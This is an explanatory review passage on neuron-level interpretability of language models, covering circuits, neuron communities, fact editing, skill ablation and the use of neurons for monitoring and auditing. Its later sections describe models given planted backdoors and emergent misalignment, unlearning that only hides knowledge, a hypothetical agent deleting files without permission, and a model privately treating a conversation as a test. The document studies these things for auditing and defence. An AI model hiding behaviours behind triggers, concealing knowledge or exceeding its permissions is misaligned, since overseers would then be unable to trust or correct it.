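The slope at one point can be misleading because it changes with the activation. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which calculates slopes only once. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. For example, it keeps the attention weights, and the number by which normalisation divides the stream, at their values for the current text.

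RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as it does in gated neurons. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the usual calculation of value times slope credits each with the full 6, for a total of 12. Halving the slope credits each with 3, so the total equals the product.

Attribution only suggests which neurons to keep. To test a circuit, the researchers set all the neurons outside it to their averages in the original model and checked how much of the preference remained. If m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron at its average, a circuit that gives 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. They also ablated the circuit by setting only its neurons to their averages. If m then falls to 0.2, 5% of the preference survives, so the circuit leaves out little that matters.

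About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 both tests gave nearly perfect results. Existing SAEs for the same model did no better with circuits of the same size. They had done somewhat better than neurons under integrated gradients, so this older attribution method was part of the reason neurons had looked worse. Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction error, which a circuit of SAE features may need to include even though nobody can interpret it.

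A person still can't understand agreement just by reading 200 numbers, because the test left attention running normally, and attention has to carry information from the subject to the verb. There are also far more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

Their second example was naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, which required two steps of reasoning. A model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. The researchers used attribution to pick out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they selected 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

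They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, as one would expect if the group represents the intermediate step. Five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's first choice when scaled. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model give the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

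These interventions are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin". The neuron labels are less certain, since the "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions were meaningful, which leaves the other 234 unexplained. A useful check would be to give people 257 influential neurons from an unrelated question and see how often they could find a similar explanation involving Texas.

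### Groups of neurons that recur

Researchers found both of these circuits by starting with a task they had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for groups of neurons and then investigated what they did. Their study, published by Goodfire, used 10 million pieces of text and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

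For each text, a program found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next word. It then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together unusually often. If two neurons are each on the list for 1% of the texts, they would appear together by chance about 1,000 times in 10 million texts. The program linked a pair only if its count was at least eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 in this example. A clustering program then divided the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

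The researchers tested these communities on another 10 million texts by setting neurons to zero. They measured the change in the model's prediction with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is each word's original probability, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all words. Suppose a model gives one word 90% and another 10%. If an intervention changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76.

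A community had to pass three tests on a text. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7), which showed that it was necessary. Keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged (a divergence of at most 0.2), which showed that it was sufficient within those layers. Removing all the neurons in those layers, including the community, had to change the prediction considerably, because otherwise any group of neurons would pass the second test.

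In the second and third tests, the researchers left in place seventeen "always-on" neurons, which were on the list for more than a fifth of all texts. Some of them may supply a roughly constant signal that the model needs whatever the text is about. Replacing neurons with their averages instead of zeros might have made it unnecessary to exempt some of them.

| Community | Neurons | Example text | Prediction | After removal |
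|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential | crucial |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Addition | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Copying a name | 7 | A warning about a file called Delta.exe | Delta | location |

The first community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has one neuron in each of six layers, and the researchers tested it on 8,000 texts that ended in "an". Removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, which is lower than when only the six were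 removed, perhaps because some of the other neurons promote unsuitable words that the six normally outweigh.

The neurons in this community are also clearly redundant. On 100 texts, with the layers' other neurons already removed, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, preserved most of the behaviour on its own, with a divergence of 0.68, yet removing it made hardly any difference. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore have revealed nothing important here. In the community that copies names, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

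The method found thousands of communities, but most texts remain unexplained. A community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the texts, and in at least 12 layers on 3.3%. These successes are partial explanations, because the rest of the model runs normally. Some would also occur by chance. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities in a smaller run, the shuffled groups passed on about 3% of the texts, compared with about 10% for the real ones.

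The method's successes are mostly simple behaviours. According to a language model's classification of one set of communities, 31% of the texts they covered involved completing common phrases and 20% involved suppressing a particular word. Only 3% involved recalling facts, copying or calculating. The 90% of texts not covered may include behaviours that depend on many more neurons, but the method also has limitations. It looks only at the last token of each text, so it can't follow a calculation that starts at an earlier word. Each clustering also puts a neuron in just one community, even if the neuron helps with several tasks.

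### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the task. The analysis tested thousands of tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 regions contain only noise, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It analyses a BERT language model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations does better than guessing, but the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The correlations would disappear with the standard correction for multiple tests. The classifier,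 however, succeeds because even a random network preserves some information about which words are in a sentence, and the classifier can use that information even if the network doesn't.

The paper's main recommendation is to run every analysis on a suitable control as well. A copy of the network with random weights shows whether the finding depends on training. Randomising a single block shows whether it depends on that block, and shuffling the labels shows whether the analysis would find a pattern in any set of categories. Other controls include using a partly trained copy and rotating the activations at random, as Bau and colleagues did to test Network Dissection. Many of these take little computing power. A result that beats all of 20 random versions has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

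The paper also recommends that researchers report how much their findings vary with the data, the random starting weights and the choices in the analysis, and that they state whether they claim that a unit contains information or that it causes a behaviour. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. By these standards, using shuffled communities and randomised Pythia models is good practice. Interventions support the hand-picked Dallas circuit, but it has not yet been compared with a control, so it is better read as a hypothesis.

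Random controls can't help when several different explanations all pass the tests. For example, among the neurons for "an", the strongest neuron and one partner, in layer 5, reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. But that partner with a neuron in layer 12 instead also reproduces it fairly well, with a divergence of about 0.2. A researcher who stopped at the first pair that worked would publish a circuit that passes its tests but is partly arbitrary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or finding an experiment that separates them. One option is to give a neuron the activation it had on a different text, instead of zero or an average, and check whether the output changes as each explanation predicts.

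## Using single units to edit, monitor and audit models

Researchers who know which units a model uses to produce an answer should be able to change the answer by changing those units, or monitor the units for problems. Facts were a convenient early test because anyone can check whether the model's answer has changed.

### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in a version of BERT with 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". Some neurons score highly because of a sentence's wording rather than the fact, so the researchers used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most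 of them.

This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. The researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so the number is not a finding about BERT. Facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Some of the neurons for Dublin therefore probably help with capitals in general.

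Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. A probability of 0.60 would fall to 0.43 or rise to 0.79. At 0.43, "Dublin" could easily still be the model's first choice, which fits Shone and Dunlap's later finding that models recall a fact through several paths. Changing the neurons with the highest activations instead had almost no effect.

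Some effect was likely, because the researchers had selected the knowledge neurons for their influence on this same probability. In a more independent test, on new text from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.02 on texts that mentioned only the first half.

Dai and colleagues also edited the neurons' weights to update single facts or erase a whole type of fact, and described the results as promising. One way to update a fact is to replace a neuron's output vector. If a neuron fires on questions about Ireland's capital and its output vector promotes "Dublin", replacing that vector with one that promotes "Cork" will push the model towards answering "Cork".

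The method can select the wrong neurons because it scores them only on the right answer. A neuron that promotes every city name raises the probability of the right answer, "Dublin", but also of a wrong one, "London". In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) address this by using multiple-choice questions to measure how much more a neuron promotes the right option than the wrong ones. They also shuffle the options, so that a neuron that merely promotes option B is not mistaken for one that encodes relevant knowledge.

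### Knowledge or word patterns

According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), the weights of MLP layers store complex patterns of language that don't amount to knowledge. One of its arguments is that the methods used to edit facts can also change a model's grammar, which isn't factual knowledge.

Dai and colleagues' published examples are compatible with this criticism. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital, and much less active on one that praises it as a destination. The neurons for a footballer's birthplace were active on "born in Shanghai" but not on sentences about his playing for a Shanghai club. The researchers saw this as evidence that the neurons respond to the fact itself, but neurons that detect phrases such as "capital" and "born in" near the right names would behave the same way.

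An edit's consequences can help show what it changed. Suppose an edit makes the model name Cork as Ireland's capital. If the model now also places the Irish parliament in Cork and advises diplomats to fly there, the edit has changed something the model uses in reasoning. If only sentences close to the edited one change, the edit has replaced one sentence completion with another. That may be enough to correct an outdated name in a fixed set of questions, but not to make the model act on the new fact.

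### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even a correct location may not be the best place for an edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They studied whole MLP layers rather than single neurons.

To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then put back the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the probability returned. If it rose to 0.60, for example, those layers would have recovered 65% of the lost probability, which would suggest that they carry information about the Space Needle's location.

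To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes a layer's matrix of outgoing weights W:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The edit adds (v·a)u to the layer's output, where a is the list of the layer's neuron activations. ROME sets v so that v·a is large for the Space Needle and small for other subjects, and sets u to promote the new answer, such as "Paris". The edit usually changes the outgoing weights of many neurons.

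Edits at a layer generally worked no better for the facts that causal tracing found there, although they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

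Part of the reason is that nearly every edit worked. ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

An edit can work without removing the old fact, by adding a signal for "Paris" that outweighs the signal for "Seattle", wherever in the network the "Seattle" signal comes from. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results were clearly related to editing success only when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is very close to what tracing measures. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more than the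 tracing results.

### Removing one skill

Many recent studies look for neurons that serve a whole skill instead of a single fact. Removing a good set of these neurons should damage that skill and leave others intact. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) tested this for five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B and a larger Qwen model. They also count units in the attention layers as neurons, which brings the total in Llama to about 1.5 million, over three times the number of MLP neurons.

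The researchers began with an existing method that selects neurons by how often they fire on each language. Most of the resulting groups failed the test. The table shows the share of programming problems that Llama solved in at least one of three attempts, before and after the researchers set each group of neurons to zero.

| Neurons removed | Number | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
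| None | 0 | 49.4% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| "Java" neurons | 1,693 | 51.5% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| "Python" neurons | 2,752 | 39.4% | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| "JavaScript" neurons | 1,994 | 44.4% | 41.4% | 47.1% |
| Neurons for all languages | 14,304 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the "Python" neurons harmed the model's Java and JavaScript more than its Python, and removing the "JavaScript" neurons improved its JavaScript. The benchmark has 164 problems per language, so a change of two points is three or four problems, but a fall from 41% to 26% is much harder to attribute to chance. A neuron can fire mostly on Python and still contribute to the model's performance in other languages.

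Yin and colleagues then replaced the firing rate with a score that includes a neuron's effect:

score = average of |activation| × |slope of the loss|

A neuron counts as specific to a programming language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. For example, a neuron that scores 0.30 for Java would pass if its next-highest score were 0.18 for C++, but not if it were 0.25. The highest-ranked neurons that passed made up less than 0.7% of Llama's neurons. When the researchers removed the neurons specific to one language, performance in that language fell sharply, while performance in the others changed little.

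This is good evidence that the damage can be largely confined to one language. It is weaker evidence of what the neurons do, because a program fails its tests whether the algorithm is wrong or a bracket is missing. The number of neurons per language isn't very informative either. Llama had 4,656 for Python and 315 for Go, partly because the score favours languages that produce strong activations.

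Neurons for cultural knowledge show a more natural kind of spillover. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, searched six models for neurons that help with questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. They excluded neurons that mattered when the model was given only the answer choices, since those probably help with the test format, and neurons that mostly helped the model repeat a country's name from a passage.

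Removing the remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, lowered scores on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30%. The tests included topics that the researchers had not used in the search, such as education and holidays. Scores on general language tests were largely unaffected, although those on a common-sense test fell moderately, probably because some of its questions are about particular countries. Removing the neurons for one culture also harmed knowledge of related cultures.

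### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Most tools for monitoring or controlling a model from the inside need training. A classifier needs examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and a sparse autoencoder needs a large collection of activations. In the second part of their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons of openly available models could be used for monitoring or control without further training.

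Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each purpose, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words that the J-lens linked to their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or for passages similar to a description, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

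A trained classifier is a better choice than individual neurons for a company that already has thousands of labelled examples. Neurons are more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet. A developer could pick a few relevant neurons, use them to find suspicious texts, and have people label those texts to train a classifier.

Small differences in accuracy matter when harmful text is rare. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, a detector that flags 1% of the harmless ones gives reviewers about 10,000 false alarms, while a classifier that flags 0.1% gives them about 1,000.

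Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors for steering. A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream only when something in the text activates it. To steer a model, a researcher adds the vector regardless of the text, for example by adding four times the vector at every token. In their tests, this changed the models' behaviour about as well as vectors trained for steering.

That comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, prompting the model to behave differently. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, found that prompting worked better than every other method it tested on two Gemma models, with fine-tuning second. Internal steering may still be useful when a developer wants an effect that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

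Hewitt trained a single vector to produce four behaviours at four strengths, and treats this as evidence against the idea that one direction has one meaning. Hewitt rejects the objection that trained vectors are too unnatural to count, arguing that nobody has properly defined a "natural" vector and that trained vectors often steer better than the supposedly natural ones. A neuron's output vector w is arguably more natural than most, because the model itself adds it in normal use. This supports using it at strengths the neuron normally reaches. If the neuron's activation never exceeds 5, its behaviour on ordinary text doesn't show what adding 50w will do.

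### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a base model, so each neuron in the new model has a counterpart at the same position in the old one. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training. An auditor can therefore look for the neurons that changed and use what they did in the base model as a clue to what the new model has learned.

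They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden problem. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A third group had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, where a model is trained on text that another model wrote and picks up a trait the text doesn't mention.

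Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and built methods that search for hidden behaviours by comparing weights. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Comparing weights is especially useful for finding backdoors, because tests on ordinary prompts may never include the trigger, but the changed weights are present whatever the prompt.

These models are easier to audit than the ones an auditor would usually face. Someone had planted a behaviour in each of them, usually with a short period of training, while a commercial model goes through many kinds of further training at once, most of them harmless. Testing the methods on harmless fine-tuned models would help show how often the methods raise false alarms. Comparing a model with its base also requires the base model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

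Shone and Dunlap applied the same approach to unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a test of that knowledge does not prove it is gone.

### Unusual inputs and complex behaviour

People most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, which often happens on inputs unlike those used to describe its neurons. testingthewaters therefore objects that a good theory should predict what happens in new situations, and that an explanation is useful only if people learn more from it about the model's behaviour than they could from reading the prompt. testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and strings known to make models behave strangely.

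A neuron's activation is part of the model's calculation on every input, so a researcher can always record it exactly, even when the input is unusual. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text may reconstruct the activations from such inputs badly. But even with an exact recording, the neuron's label, such as "harmful request", may be wrong on a jailbreak written as a poem.

Tigges and colleagues have some evidence that labels can work beyond the texts used to write them, since a model used their descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons unusually strongly. This shows that the descriptions include something that drives the neuron, but not that they would predict what it does on a jailbreak written without that neuron in mind. A suitable experiment would fix the descriptions in advance, use them to predict activations on jailbreaks and gibberish, and check whether knowing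 those activations helps people predict the model's answer better than the prompt alone.

A related objection is that people can't predict complex behaviour from correct names for neurons. Suppose an AI agent has neurons for passwords, deleting files and asking permission, and all three fire during a task. The agent may be about to ask for permission, or it may be about to delete the files despite having noticed that it lacks permission. What it does depends on how attention and later layers combine these signals, possibly over hundreds of steps.

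Errors in the descriptions can also add up. If a prediction requires 50 neurons to behave as described, and each description is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all 50 will be right only 8% of the time. Errors matter less in real models because several neurons often affect the output in the same way. The experiments on subject–verb agreement and state capitals show that researchers can use groups of neurons to predict the effects of an intervention, but those behaviours involve one or two steps and a short answer.

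A neuron that reliably fires before a model misuses a password would be useful for monitoring even if nobody could explain the whole decision. Developers can directly measure its reliability, including on jailbreaks. This answers the objection for known kinds of misuse, but developers can't test a monitor on a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### What developers, auditors and affected people can learn

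A developer has the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model, and can retrain it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering models towards work that can help with safety now. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. The team's priorities include monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

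A neuron that becomes more active during training can be an early sign that the training is teaching something unintended, and can suggest which training examples to inspect. The developer can then remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, which is a much stronger test than the neuron's label. The culture study found that training on general language tests damaged cultural knowledge more when it updated parts of the model with many culture neurons, so a developer might leave those parts unchanged.

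An auditor usually has less access to a model than its developer does, and wants to know whether the model has problems that the developer missed or didn't disclose. A finding about a neuron gives the auditor a lead. If a neuron linked to a company's name changed a lot during fine-tuning, the auditor can write prompts about that company and see whether the model treats it differently. If it does, the prompts and answers are evidence that others can check without trusting the neuron's description. If it doesn't, the auditor may have used the wrong prompts, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

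Auditors also have alternatives to neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods, because a description can help rebuild the vector, and so be rewarded in training, without being true.

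A person affected by a model's decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, wants to know which facts led to the decision, whether those facts were correct, and what would have changed the result. Suppose the model approves applications that score above zero, and this applicant's scored −0.3. An engineer finds that a neuron labelled "foreign address" was active, and that ablating it raises the score to +0.2. The neuron affected the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the address was the reason, because the same neuron might also respond to a short credit history.

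If ablating the neuron left the score at −0.3, the result would be just as hard to interpret, because other neurons might still have used the address. Changing the address on the application and running the model again answers the applicant's question more directly and requires no knowledge of neurons. Finding the neuron can give a reason to test the address, but the applicant would depend on the lender to look for the neuron and report what it found.
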